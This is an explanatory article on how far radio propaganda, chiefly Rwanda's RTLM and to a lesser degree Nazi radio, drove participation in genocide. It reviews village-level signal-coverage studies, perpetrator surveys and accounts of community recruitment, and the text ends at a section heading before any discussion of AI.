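# Radio propaganda and mass killing: what Rwanda, Nazi Germany and later cases show about persuasion at scale, and what they imply for AI

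## What were these broadcasts, and how can their effect be measured?

Radio propaganda is the use of broadcasts to persuade a mass audience to adopt a political position or act on it. It accompanied two of the twentieth century's genocides. The Nazi government controlled German radio from 1933, while it persecuted and then murdered the Jews of Europe. In Rwanda, in 1994, the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) urged the Hutu majority to kill the Tutsi minority. It is hard to establish how much of the killing the propaganda caused. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing villages that could hear a station with nearby villages where hills blocked the signal. Their results also bear on the newer concern that AI systems could persuade people on the same scale.

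### Rwanda

Tutsi made up about a tenth of Rwanda's population in 1991, and nearly everyone else was Hutu. Tutsi had once been the ruling elite. After independence from Belgium in 1962, the country became a one-party state under Hutu control, and repeated violence drove hundreds of thousands of Tutsi abroad. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of about four thousand, mostly the children of those refugees, invaded from Uganda. The government and the RPF signed a peace agreement at Arusha, in Tanzania, in August 1993, and a weak United Nations force arrived to help install a transitional government.

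On 6 April 1994, attackers whose identity remains disputed shot down the plane of President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu. Within days, extremist factions of the Hutu parties had seized the government, and the killing of Tutsi, and of Hutu who opposed it, spread across the country. The killing ended in July, when the RPF defeated the army and the militias. UN News (2003) put the death toll at about 800,000, and scholarly estimates range from 500,000 to a million.

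Much of this violence was local. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014), the main statistical study of RTLM, describes militias with members in every part of the country, who put up roadblocks and planned massacres. It also describes large numbers of civilians armed with machetes and clubs, who often lived in the same village as their victims. *Echoes of violence* (Li 2004), which draws on three months of fieldwork, stresses how routine the work became, with crews taking turns at roadblock duty, patrols and searches, sometimes under leaders they had elected. The local nature of the violence matters for measurement because comparing villages would reveal little about persuasion if a few army units had done all the killing on orders from the capital.

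RTLM, formally a private company, went on air in July 1993, a month before the peace agreement. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), the United Nations court that tried the station's founders, found in *The Prosecutor v. Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze* (2003) that President Habyarimana was the largest shareholder and that members of his party owned most of the company. Nahimana and Barayagwiza controlled the management through a steering committee that acted as a board of directors. Nahimana, a historian, had run the state information office from 1990. At RTLM he wrote editorials and gave journalists texts to read. Barayagwiza, a lawyer in the foreign ministry, had helped found a party that admitted no Tutsi. The party's youth wing became one of the militias that carried out the killings.

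The government was divided over the station. The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, complained to RTLM in writing in October 1993 and called its managers to two meetings, because he thought the broadcasts promoted ethnic division and opposition to the peace agreement. Presenters mocked him on air. He was preparing a case to present to the council of ministers when he and his family were murdered on 7 April 1994. After that the station was in effect the voice of the new government, and it called openly for the extermination of the Tutsi until it went off the air in July.

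The ICTR convicted both founders and the newspaper editor Hassan Ngeze of genocide and incitement to genocide. UN News noted that these were the first convictions of their kind since the Nuremberg tribunal sentenced the Nazi publisher Julius Streicher to death in 1946. The appeals chamber quashed most of the guilty verdicts in 2007, according to *UN Appeals Court Rules Out Genocide Conspiracy in ‘Media Case'* (2007). There is less dispute about who backed the station than about what they were guilty of. Li also calls RTLM semi-private and reports its links to a circle of high-ranking Hutu extremists.

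Rural Rwandans had few other sources of news. Dozens of independent newspapers existed, but many people in the countryside could not read them. The other national station, the government's Radio Rwanda, had a reputation for telling listeners little. On the morning after the president's death it apparently played only classical music, while RTLM reported what was happening.

### Germany

German radio grew up under the Weimar Republic, the democracy that followed the First World War. It carried almost no politics until 1929, when the government introduced political news that favoured its side, at a time when the Nazi party was gaining votes. This lasted until Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Within weeks the stations were broadcasting for the Nazis in the campaign for the last election in which other parties could compete, and the dictatorship controlled radio from then on. Joseph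 Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, called it "the most important instrument of mass influence that exists anywhere", though he was not a neutral judge.

The German case is useful to researchers because radio content changed twice within about four years, from no politics to news against the Nazis' interest, and then to Nazi propaganda. If radio has an effect of its own, that effect should change direction when the content does, and *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) reports that it did. Rwanda offers no such sequence, since RTLM existed for only a year and was hostile to Tutsi both before and after the president's death. But the Rwandan case lets researchers study participation in mass killing directly, while the German research on radio deals mainly with votes and with persecution in the years before the war.

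### Why listeners and non-listeners make a poor comparison

The simplest study would be to ask killers and non-killers whether they had listened to RTLM, but this could not show whether listening led people to kill. It would very probably show a strong correlation. One witness told the ICTR that radios and weapons were the two key objects at the roadblocks. But a man at a roadblock may have been listening because he was already a militiaman and wanted to know where to search, or had hours to fill. The correlation would look the same if joining the killers had led to the listening.

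People also choose stations that suit them. Many of the Rwandans Li interviewed remembered comparing broadcasts from different stations, arguing about them and doubting them. Listeners who already feared or hated Tutsi had more reason to stay with RTLM, and perhaps they would have been more willing than others to kill even without it.

Comparing regions with and without good reception avoids the bias that comes from people choosing whether to listen, but the broadcaster still chose where to put its transmitters. RTLM had a 1,000-watt main transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the northwest, and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. Mount Muhe is the second-highest mountain in the country, which makes it a good site for a mast. It is also in an area with a large Hutu majority, the home region of leading politicians of Hutu Power, the extremist coalition behind the genocide. Regions with good reception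 therefore differed from those without it in many other ways.

Yanagizawa-Drott expects a simple comparison of areas with good and poor reception to understate the effect of radio. Reception was best in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived and the advancing RPF ended the killing earlier, so comparing north and south might make the broadcasts look harmless or even protective. The comparison could exaggerate the effect if the station had aimed at places prone to violence.

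### Two villages and a hill

The way around both problems came from a study of whether television keeps people away from village associations in Indonesia, *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009). In the mountains of Java, the number of channels a village could receive depended partly on which peaks blocked the signal. Within a district, villages with good and bad reception looked roughly alike in other respects. Each extra channel was associated with about fourteen more minutes a day of television and radio combined, and with about 7 percent fewer social groups in the village. Where there are no records of who watched or listened, researchers can use the same method with calculated signal strength in place of survey answers.

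The calculation begins with the transmitter's position, antenna height, power and frequency. FM signals travel mostly in straight lines, so the shape of the land between mast and listener strongly affects reception. An article in Radio World, a trade magazine, shows why a simple formula based on power and average terrain is inadequate. For one typical station, the formula puts the edge of good reception 28.3 kilometres away, and it would give the same distance even if an infinitely tall granite wall stood 17 kilometres from the mast.

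Engineers therefore use the irregular terrain model, also called Longley-Rice, which dates from 1968. It combines transmitter data with a digital relief map to predict signal strength at any given point. In *Using Electromagnetic Signal Propagation Models for Radio and Television Broadcasts*, a guide for social scientists, Crabtree and Kern (2018) note that ground measurements have repeatedly confirmed the model's predictions and that the American broadcasting regulator relies on it more than on any other model.

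For Rwanda, Yanagizawa-Drott used the model to mark each 90-by-90-metre square where an ordinary receiver should have worked. A village's predicted coverage is the share of its area in these squares. RTLM's coverage averaged 18.5 percent, compared with 86 percent for Radio Rwanda, which had eight transmitters. RTLM's coverage varied widely between villages, with a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points.

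Two hypothetical villages in the same commune, the administrative unit one level above the village, each have about 5,000 people and lie 30 kilometres from the mast, at 1,700 metres above sea level. A ridge stands between the mast and the second village, so the model predicts coverage of 0.6 for the first village and 0.1 for the second. Neither the villagers nor the broadcasters chose this difference. If courts later prosecute 440 people for taking part in the genocide in the first village and 400 in the second, the 10 percent gap could be the effect of the broadcasts, provided the ridge has no other connection with violence.

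A single pair proves nothing, since chance could easily produce 40 extra cases, and real villages never match so neatly. A regression does the matching across many villages at once, 1,065 of them in the Rwandan study:

log(prosecutions) = β × coverage + controls + commune effect + error

The coefficient of interest, β, is the change associated with moving from no coverage to full coverage. The equation controls for distance to the masts because the station chose where to put them, and places near a mast may also be near many other things. Distance alone accounts for 44 percent of the variation in Rwandan coverage. The equation also controls for altitude, because higher villages get better reception and may also be poorer or more isolated. It includes the squares of both distance and altitude to allow for curved relationships.

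The commune effect is what statisticians call a fixed effect. Each commune gets its own term, which accounts for everything its villages have in common, measured or not, such as a brutal mayor or a history of earlier massacres. Only differences between villages in the same commune remain. The drawback is that the method discards the 72 percent of the variation in coverage that lies between communes. The German study uses fixed effects for both place and time, so it compares each place with its own past after allowing for changes that affected every place at once.

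Taking the logarithm makes it easier to compare a village with 800 cases to one with 80, because differences are then proportional. Results are in log points, where a gap of *x* means multiplying by *e* to the power *x*, and *e* is about 2.718. For small gaps this is almost the same as a percentage, but half a log point is an increase of 65 percent. In the imaginary pair, 440 prosecutions against 400 is a gap of 0.095 log points for a difference in coverage of one half. So β is about 0.19, and full coverage would be associated with 21 percent more prosecutions than none. Since few villages differ by that much, researchers often report the effect of one standard deviation of coverage instead. Here the standard deviation is 0.225, so the effect would be 0.225 × 0.19, or roughly 4 percent.

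This method assumes that the ridge affected the violence only through its effect on radio reception. That cannot be proven, but one way to test it is to check whether the remaining variation in coverage is correlated with things the broadcasts could not have changed. Yanagizawa-Drott checked population in 1991, distance to towns and roads, and several others, and found no clear relation with any of them.

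Another check is a placebo test, in which the researcher repeats the calculation with something that should have no effect. If an effect appears, the original result is suspect. For Rwanda, the placebo was the signal of Radio Rwanda, whose content was much milder than RTLM's. If villages with good reception were more violent for some reason unconnected with RTLM's message, Radio Rwanda's signal should predict violence too. A placebo test can also use an outcome from before the broadcasts. Crabtree and Kern cite research showing that the 1999 signal strength of NTV, a Russian television channel, had no relation to how people had voted in 1995, before the channel was widely available.

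### What the comparison leaves out

This kind of design estimates the effect of being able to receive a station, not the effect of listening to it, because no one knows who listened. According to the ICTR, almost everyone had a radio and listened to RTLM, but the 1991 census found radios in about a third of households. Both may be partly true, since neighbours share sets and pass on news, but neither gives an audience figure for any village. Crabtree and Kern point out that the effect of reception is more useful for policy anyway, since a government can jam a transmitter but cannot decide who tunes in.

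The two villages may also influence each other. Suppose the broadcasts bring out a militia in the first village, and the militia then crosses the ridge and recruits in the second. Violence rises in both villages, so the gap between them understates the effect of radio, which caused the whole increase. Economists call this a spillover, and estimates of the total effect that leave it out can be badly wrong. Researchers can estimate the spillover by adding the radio coverage of neighbouring villages to the equation.

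Refining the equation cannot show, however, whether the genocide would have happened without radio. Both villages lived under the same coup, with the same army and militias operating around them. The comparison misses any effect common to the whole country, including anything RTLM did to embolden the leaders in Kigali, whose orders reached villages with and without a signal. The estimate could also overstate the station's effect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about a tenth of participation to the station, by calculating how many people the courts would have prosecuted if coverage had been zero everywhere. He adds in a footnote that the figure does not account for how politicians might have reacted to losing their station. They would still have had Radio Rwanda and an administration that reached into every village.

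## How much of the violence in Rwanda did RTLM cause?

Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM accounts for about a tenth of the violence, measured by the number of people whom Rwanda's local courts accused of violent crimes during the genocide (roughly 510,000) rather than by deaths. The estimate's reliability depends on what those accusations measure and on how he extrapolates from differences between neighbouring villages to the whole country.

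### Who counts as a participant

Because nobody kept a record of who took part in the killing, the study uses the files of the gacaca courts. Rwanda created these village courts from 2001 because it had hundreds of thousands of suspects to try. Lay volunteers presided over hearings modelled on old village assemblies (Hirondelle News Agency, 2007). Local people named the suspects, and the courts sorted them by the seriousness of the alleged crime.

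The most serious category covered about 77,000 people: planners and organisers of the genocide, and leaders in the parties, the army and the militias. At village level these were mostly militia members, so Yanagizawa-Drott calls their crimes militia violence. The next category covered about 433,000 people accused of killing, wounding or helping in an attack without belonging to an armed group, which he calls individual violence. The study leaves out a third category, for offences against property, which covered about 309,000 people.

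The labels describe the crimes only roughly. According to Human Rights Watch's *Justice Compromised* (2011), the top category also included mass murderers and rapists, whether or not they belonged to a militia. "Individual" violence could also be committed by groups. Yanagizawa-Drott himself cites research in which the average group of attackers had 116 members.

He describes the people in his data as prosecuted, but most of them had not yet stood trial. His national totals, 77,269 and 432,557, exactly match the list of suspects that Hirondelle reported in April 2007, when the courts had tried only about 60,000 people since opening nationwide in July 2006. The list was still growing, and in December 2007 the head of the gacaca service explained that information from the trials had led to more suspects, according to *Approximately a Million People Have Appeared Before Gacaca Courts* (2007).

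False or missing accusations would distort the result only if how common they were varied with the strength of RTLM's signal. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests this could have happened, because if the broadcasts led to more deaths, fewer witnesses would have survived to name the killers, and the data would understate the effect.

The units he calls villages are administrative sectors, with about 4,850 inhabitants on average. Rwanda had 1,513 of them, and he could match court records, maps and census data for 1,065. The average sector had 388 people accused, about 8 percent of its 1991 population, with 59 accused of militia violence and 330 of individual violence.

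### The effect inside a village's own borders

Written out in full, the main regression is:

log(h_vci) = β_v · r_ci + X′_ci · π + γ_c + ε_ci

Here h_vci is the number of people accused of violence of type v (militia, individual or both combined) in village i of commune c, and r_ci is predicted coverage. Twenty villages had no accused, and zero has no logarithm, so Yanagizawa-Drott adds one to every village's count before taking the log. He estimates β_v separately for each type.

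X_ci is the set of controls, and π gives their coefficients. The basic controls include distance to the mast, latitude, longitude, altitude and the variation in altitude within the village. A longer list adds population, population density, the direction in which the land slopes, and distances to the nearest town, main road and border. γ_c is the commune effect, and ε_ci is the error. Because nearby villages tend to have similar errors, the standard errors allow for correlation between villages up to 50 kilometres apart.

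For total violence, β is 0.507 with commune effects alone, 0.526 with the basic controls and 0.484 with the longer list of controls. Adding controls hardly changes the estimate, as one would expect if the ridges are located at random within communes.

The estimated coefficients of 0.484 and 0.526 imply that a village with full coverage had 62 to 69 percent more people accused than one with none. An increase in coverage of one standard deviation, or 22.5 percentage points, corresponds to 12 to 13 percent more accused, which is 45 to 50 more people in an average village. The same increase corresponds to 13 to 14 percent more people accused of militia violence and 10 to 11 percent more accused of individual violence, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

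The estimates are imprecise. The standard error on 0.484 is 0.235, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.94. Full coverage might have raised participation by 2 percent or by more than 150 percent. For individual violence, the interval includes zero, and the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The evidence that RTLM had some effect is therefore much better than the evidence about how large the effect was.

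The estimate also comes entirely from comparisons within communes. In a 2009 draft, Yanagizawa-Drott reports a negative raw relation between coverage and accusations per inhabitant. The coefficient is −0.717 log points, meaning that fully covered villages had about half the rate of villages without a signal. The regional totals help to explain this. Hirondelle reported that the South Province had 43 percent of all suspects and the North Province, where reception was best, had only 6 percent. Once the draft compares villages only within the same commune and adds the controls, the coefficient becomes +0.571. That reversal is reasonable because the RPF advanced early in the north and the Tutsi population there was smaller. But no cruder comparison in the data shows a positive relation, so the finding depends on accepting the comparison within communes.

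Violence also rose unevenly with coverage. The draft groups villages by coverage and compares each group with villages that had less than 10 percent. Militia violence was higher in villages with 10 to 20 percent coverage, which is puzzling, but barely differed in those with 20 to 70 percent. Above 70 percent, villages had between 81 and 135 percent more people accused of militia violence per inhabitant. The published article shows the same sharp rise in militia violence at high coverage and no clear pattern for individual violence. People may have been readier to join a militia when most of their neighbours were hearing the same message, although the article allows for other explanations. Coverage of 70 percent is more than two standard deviations above the mean, so only a few villages can have produced the jump, and the margins of error are wide.

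### A station without the message, and a count without the courts

The placebo test with Radio Rwanda's signal checks whether good reception alone went with violence. It also guards against a problem with using court cases to measure violence. After the genocide, Radio Rwanda became the main outlet of the new, Tutsi-led government, and it might have encouraged survivors to bring cases. Areas with a better Radio Rwanda signal would then have more accusations even if the station had nothing to do with the killing.

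Yanagizawa-Drott finds no significant effect of Radio Rwanda in any version of the regression. When the equation for total violence includes both stations, the coefficient is 0.560 for RTLM and −0.004 for Radio Rwanda. But the Radio Rwanda estimate has a standard error of 0.275, so its confidence interval includes an effect of about 0.5 log points, nearly as large as RTLM's. The test supports the study but is not decisive.

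His other check uses a national household survey from 1999 and 2000 instead of court records. The survey asked women who headed households how many children they had borne and how many had died. It covered about 2,400 households in 332 villages, and he kept only the women who were at least 20 in 1994. More of their children had died where RTLM's predicted coverage was higher. The relation held only for households that had lived in the same village during the genocide. The children who had died were mainly sons, which fits the killers' targeting of men and boys.

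The survey did not record when or how the children died, and it could not reach families with no survivors. Still, it is hard to think of another reason why fewer sons had died where a hill stood between the village and a radio mast, and why this held only among people who were there in 1994. The check is valuable because its weaknesses differ from those of the gacaca files, and village courts that accused too many people could not have produced this result.

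The main result also holds when he leaves out any one district, or the 1 percent of villages with the most people accused. It is more sensitive to extreme villages when he uses plain counts instead of logarithms.

### Militias in the next village

To measure spillovers, Yanagizawa-Drott calculates the average coverage of all other villages within 10 kilometres, giving more weight to those with more people, and does the same for villages between 10 and 20 kilometres away. He then puts these averages in the equation:

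log(h_vci) = λ_vd · r̄_dci + X̄′_dci · φ_d + γ_c + ε_ci

The bars mark averages over neighbouring villages, d is the distance band, and λ_vd is the spillover. He made no assumption about its sign, because violence nearby might have drawn people in or let them leave the killing to others.

For militia violence, the coefficient on coverage in neighbouring villages within 10 kilometres (λ) is 2.18. Militia violence therefore rose by about 48 percent for each standard deviation (about 0.18) of neighbours' coverage. When he adds the village's own coverage, the coefficient is 2.04 for the neighbours' coverage and 0.505 for the village's own. He finds no effect beyond 10 kilometres, and no clear spillover at any distance for individual violence.

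The coefficient for coverage in nearby villages (2.04) is about four times the one for coverage in the village itself (0.505), but it applies to far more people. About 96,600 people lived within 10 kilometres of an average village, some twenty times the village's own population. Per person within reach of the signal, coverage in nearby villages therefore had about a fifth of the effect of coverage in the village itself. This smaller effect is more plausible, and it agrees with what some perpetrators told interviewers about militiamen who arrived from neighbouring hills to lead the larger attacks.

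The spillover is nevertheless the most fragile estimate in the study. Villages in the same commune have mostly the same neighbours, so their neighbours' coverage is nearly the same. Commune effects and the basic controls account for about 96 percent of the variation in neighbours' coverage, and the estimate depends entirely on the rest. The 48 percent figure is based on an increase of 18 percentage points in that coverage, which is far larger than the differences the regression compares. Yanagizawa-Drott calculates that errors in the coverage map could by themselves produce a false spillover of about 0.16, but this is well below 0.53, the lower end of the confidence interval for the spillover estimate of 2.04.

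### Schooling and the size of the minority

RTLM coverage was most strongly associated with violence where the fewest Hutu household heads could read. The 2009 draft divides communes into three equal groups by this literacy rate. In the least literate group, villages with full coverage had about four and a half times as many accused people per inhabitant as villages with none. In the middle group they had 71 percent more, and in the most literate group there was no difference.

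The published version reports a similar pattern for primary schooling. The effect of full coverage was about half a log point lower where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was one standard deviation (six percentage points) higher. Yanagizawa-Drott describes this as an effect about 50 percent weaker. But the average effect is only about half a log point, so the coefficient implies that the effect vanishes there, as it does in the draft's most literate communes.

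Schooling could have made RTLM more persuasive rather than less, because Rwandan schools had taught a version of history built on ethnic stereotypes. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks literacy mattered because it gave people access to the independent newspapers. His analysis controls for household wealth, measured by the share of homes with cement floors. But schooling was not distributed at random, and the census reports it only for whole communes, so some other feature of the better-educated communes may explain the weaker effect.

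The broadcasts also had less effect where Tutsi made up more of the population. In the draft, full coverage was associated with about two and a half times as many accused per inhabitant in communes where the Tutsi minority was smaller than the median, and with no increase in the others. In the published results, only individual violence shows this pattern. Having fewer Hutu to persuade would not explain that, because it would reduce both types of violence. Ordinary villagers may have thought it too dangerous to attack a larger group, while the militias, with better weapons, had less to fear.

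### From coefficients to 51,000 people

To estimate the national total, Yanagizawa-Drott sets coverage to zero in every village and works out how many accused the equations would then predict. An average village shows how this works for militia violence. It had 59 accused, coverage of 0.185, and neighbours with average coverage of 0.187. Without RTLM, the logarithm of its count falls by

0.505 × 0.185 + 2.04 × 0.187 = 0.475

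and 59 × *e* to the power −0.475 is about 37. So the station would account for 22 of the 59. The national share is lower than this example suggests, partly because so many of the accused lived in the south, where few could receive RTLM.

He adds up the results for all villages and scales them to the whole country. Because the coefficients are uncertain, he repeats the calculation 500 times with values drawn at random from their margins of error, and reports the average.

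| | Accused | Predicted without RTLM | Difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence, direct effect only | 77,269 | 71,311 | 5,958 | 7.7% |
| Militia violence, with spillovers | 77,269 | 54,841 | 22,428 | 29.0% |
| Individual violence | 432,557 | 404,240 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
| Total, with spillovers | 509,826 | 459,111 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

Spillovers account for the difference between the two militia rows, about 16,500 people or 21.3 percentage points. The article's text gives 22.3 points, apparently by mistake, since 29.0 minus 7.7 is 21.3.

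The 9.9 percent estimate has a wide margin of error. The standard deviation across the 500 repetitions is about 21,000 people, so two standard deviations in either direction give a range from about 8,000 to 93,000 people, or from under 2 percent to 18 percent of all participation. Some parts of the total are also better supported than others. More than half of the 51,000 comes from individual violence, for which the direct effect is least certain, and nearly a third comes from spillovers, which have the difficulty just described. The direct effect on militia violence is the best-supported result in the study, but it contributes only about 6,000 people.

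Successive versions of the research differ less on RTLM's total share of the violence than on its division between direct effects and spillovers. In 2009, Yanagizawa-Drott put the share at about 9 percent without estimating spillovers. He attributed to the station some 5,200 of the 64,000 cases of organised violence in his sample, or about 8 percent. The 2012 working paper and the published article both put the overall share at 10 percent. Counting only the direct effects gives a total of about 34,000 people, or 7 percent.

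### Why the number of deaths is much less certain

The figure of 50,000 deaths that often accompanies the estimate is extrapolated from the number of people accused, because there are no reliable death counts by village. Yanagizawa-Drott takes a conservative national toll of 500,000 and assumes that deaths were proportional to the number of accused, an assumption he himself calls "speculative". He therefore attributes a tenth of the deaths to RTLM, the same share as for participants.

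The true figure could be higher. Militiamen and other armed groups were a small minority of the perpetrators but probably did most of the killing, and the estimated share is largest for militia violence. If deaths had been proportional to militia violence alone, the same calculation would give 29 percent of 500,000, or 145,000.

RTLM may, however, have caused a smaller share of the deaths than of the participation. About three quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi died. Where a massacre would have happened anyway, fifty more attackers might not have increased the number of victims, even though they would all appear in the court records. RTLM's effect on individual violence was also concentrated in places with relatively few Tutsi, where each additional participant had fewer people to attack. The household survey suggests that RTLM's signal led to more deaths, but it doesn't provide a national estimate.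 Assuming that deaths rose in proportion to participation could therefore greatly overstate or understate the number RTLM caused.

### What the calculation leaves in place

The calculation sets RTLM coverage to zero but keeps the commune effect as it was in 1994, including the influence of the coup, the army, the militias and the local administration. The 9.9 percent figure is therefore based on the assumption that the same government would have organised the same genocide without RTLM.

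The remaining 90 percent does not measure the importance of everything else, because causes that work together do not divide an outcome into shares that add up to 100. Without the government campaign, nearly all the violence might have disappeared, including the part the calculation assigns to the radio. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, argues that the messages "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence". Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* calls this plausible and points out that an estimate of local effects cannot disprove it. Every village in the data was in that context, so the regression includes no case of RTLM broadcasting to a country at peace.

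The estimate comes closer to answering a narrower question that governments faced at the time: whether jamming RTLM would have reduced the violence. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, asked for someone to jam the station. The US Department of Defense put the cost at about 4 million dollars, and State Department officials decided against jamming. Opponents cited Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech. Yanagizawa-Drott concludes that leaving RTLM on the air caused substantial human harm, and his results support that. But the coverage map is the same for the whole year the station broadcast, so the estimate combines the effects of what listeners heard up to 6 April 1994 with the effects of what they heard afterwards. Jamming that began once the killing was under way could have prevented only the later effects.

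## Do perpetrators' accounts and the timing of attacks agree?

Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how many extra people took part in the killing because of the broadcasts, but the estimate cannot show when or how the broadcasts drew them in. The dates on which killing began in different places and the reasons killers later gave for joining provide some evidence. Straus used both in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article.

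Straus tested two claims common in books and films about the genocide, that RTLM set off the killing across the country and that it turned ordinary Hutu into killers. Dallaire, the UN commander, wrote that radio in Rwanda was "akin to the voice of God". The journalist Samantha Power wrote that killers often carried a machete in one hand and a transistor radio in the other. Straus objected that hardly anyone who made such claims had checked who could hear the station, when the worst broadcasts went out, or how listeners understood them. He studied only RTLM and only the months of the genocide, so his results don't cover the possible effects of Radio Rwanda or earlier propaganda.

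### Where the killing began first

In some regions the killing began as soon as the president died. In others it began two weeks or more later, and in one commune under government control, Giti, there was no genocide. If RTLM had set off the violence, places within its broadcast range should have been among the first to see killing. Straus had starting dates for about two thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes but no reliable map of the station's range, so he tried four guesses at what it was.

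| Assumed range of RTLM | Where killing should have begun first | Where it began |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | Everywhere at once | At different times in different regions |
| Kigali and its surroundings | In and near the capital | Early around Kigali and to the southeast, but late in parts of nearby Gitarama |
| Kigali and the area around Mount Muhe | In those two areas | Mostly early there, but just as early in many places outside the range |
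| Kigali and the lower, flatter regions | In the low country | Early or fairly early in the highest prefectures, and at all stages in the lowest |

None of the guesses fits well, but the last test is weaker than it looks because Straus assumed that mountains meant poor reception. RTLM's main transmitter stood on Mount Muhe in the northwest, and on Yanagizawa-Drott's map higher villages tend to have better reception. Straus also relied on a technician who told the tribunal that the Muhe transmitter was weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali, whereas Yanagizawa-Drott says it was ten times as powerful as the Kigali one. The early killing in the northwest therefore fits a radio effect better than Straus supposed.

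The timing fits a political explanation just as well. Straus reports that local hardliners organised fastest where the dead president and the ruling party had strong support, and the northwest was the home region of the Hutu Power leaders. Attack dates for whole regions cannot separate the influence of radio from that of the party.

The political scientist Omar McDoom told the LSE, his university, that the violence did not spread outward from Kigali. In some areas, he said, it began before the extremists took over the government three days after the president's death, and even where local officials opposed it. McDoom sees this as evidence of popular pressure. The early violence suggests that not everyone was waiting for an order from the new government, though it is weaker evidence against radio's influence, since RTLM was already on the air. But according to a review of his book in E-International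 Relations, McDoom also argues that the killing became nationwide only once the extremists controlled the central government.

### Few recordings from the weeks that mattered

Most of the victims died in the first month, between 6 April and 7 May. But many of the broadcasts quoted in the tribunal's trial judgment date from 13 May or later, and Straus points out that these cannot explain killings that had already happened. He also searched the tribunal's 34 transcripts, about 35 hours of airtime, for calls to be vigilant, to fight or kill, and to defend the nation, and for the words "exterminate" and *inyenzi* (cockroach). He found such language in the first month, but it was more frequent and virulent afterwards.

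However, only four of those transcripts come from the first month, and eleven have no date. Four programmes are far too few to show that RTLM was restrained in April, and Straus acknowledges that more extreme broadcasts may never have been recorded or may have been lost. *Studying “Radio Machete”*, a critique of research on the station, identifies convenience samples and reliance on translations as common weaknesses.

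The clearest evidence of a direct effect comes from broadcasts that named a person or place that attackers then targeted. Straus counts about ten such cases in the trial judgment, and they seem to be confined to Kigali and its surroundings. Li cites a report of one such case, in which RTLM gave the licence plate of a red van supposedly "full of accomplices". Men at a checkpoint stopped the van the same day and executed the passengers, who were Hutu dissidents.

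Straus argues that even 200 such attacks would be a tiny part of the genocide. The comparison is loose, because a single attack could kill hundreds, and the ten cases are only those the court reported. But he is probably right that this kind of incitement mattered little outside the capital, because attackers in villages already knew which of their neighbours were Tutsi.

### What the killers said

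In 2002, Straus surveyed 210 perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons across Rwanda. All had confessed and been sentenced. He asked them, "Did the radio lead you to take part in the attacks?" Of the 176 who answered, about 85 percent said no and 15 percent said yes. Nobody named radio as the most important reason for taking part or as the main cause of the genocide.

Most said that someone had recruited them in person, usually an official, a local notable or a group of violent men. They described a pattern in which local elites and young toughs formed a core, then went from house to house, or to markets, bars and public meetings, to collect men for manhunts and roadblocks. Their stated motives were pressure from other Hutu, obedience, fear of the advancing rebels, revenge, and the chance to loot or gain land.

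Prisoners have reasons to shape their stories. They could easily have blamed radio, which makes the low figure more believable, but saying that others forced them is an even better excuse. A harder problem is that people are poor judges of what influenced them. Someone who had heard for months that his Tutsi neighbours were working with the rebels might remember only the men who came to his door to recruit him.

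The minority who said yes were more often RTLM listeners than the others and tended to be younger. They had also committed more violence and were more likely to have led attacks. Straus is cautious about inferring cause, since the most hostile men may have sought out the station. At the least, his results suggest that RTLM reinforced the views of some who went on to recruit others.

Many of those who said no told him that the broadcasts were meant for the authorities. Similarly, those who said yes often told him that they had learned from the radio who was in charge and what the authorities wanted, and that the broadcasts repeated what officials were telling them in person.

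Charles Mironko, who interviewed about 100 confessed perpetrators, also concluded that media had some effect but could not alone explain why so many civilians took part. He described the ordinary killers as people whom others had "more informally persuaded to take part".

### Neighbours, relatives and second-hand radio

In *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?*, McDoom (2013) tried to measure this personal influence in Tare, a rural sector in the southwest. He mapped the homes of all 3,426 residents and marked who had joined a group that killed. The violence began on 19 April, the day after the country's new president visited the commune to mobilise the Hutu population. Over four days, attackers killed most of the sector's Tutsi. About a quarter of the adult Hutu men were implicated.

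Men who lived near killers were more likely to be killers themselves. A man's odds of being a convicted killer were about 4 percent higher for each additional percentage point of convicted killers among the people within 100 metres of his home. The relation disappeared by 300 metres. It was much stronger within households, where the odds were 21 to 25 percent higher for each percentage point. Living close to an organiser of the attacks made less difference, and the result depended on which controls McDoom included. Having Tutsi neighbours did not lower the odds.

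These figures have the same weakness as a comparison of listeners with non-listeners. Peer pressure would produce this pattern, but so could other things. Brothers and neighbours share land disputes and political loyalties, and an attack party tends to pick up whoever lives along its path. McDoom's *Antisocial capital* adds that perpetrators had more social connections overall and more connections to other perpetrators. Ties to people who stayed out of the violence made no significant difference.

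In *Killing Neighbors*, Fujii reached a similar view from interviews in prisons and two rural communities. She argues that ethnic hatred and fear do not satisfactorily explain why people joined. Killing groups drew on friendship, kinship and habits she lists as "talking, gossiping, greetings, visiting, sharing beers".

RTLM's broadcasts also reached people through others in their community. Li, who interviewed about 30 prisoners and 60 farmers through interpreters, heard about a militia member called Hakiri who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio at his ear, then gathered people and told them what he had heard. Elsewhere, groups of up to 100 people listened together outdoors to plan the next day's searches, and mayors and other educated people explained the French-language programmes to those who couldn't understand them. A farmer who joined after listening to a man like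 Hakiri could have truthfully told Straus that a neighbour had recruited him.

Researchers disagree about how far the station reached. Li says it reached more or less the whole country from early 1994, while Straus thinks large areas could not receive it, and Yanagizawa-Drott's map is closer to Straus's view. Word of mouth may also help to explain the disagreement, because some people who remembered RTLM's broadcasts may have heard about them from someone else.

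### What the tribunal decided about cause

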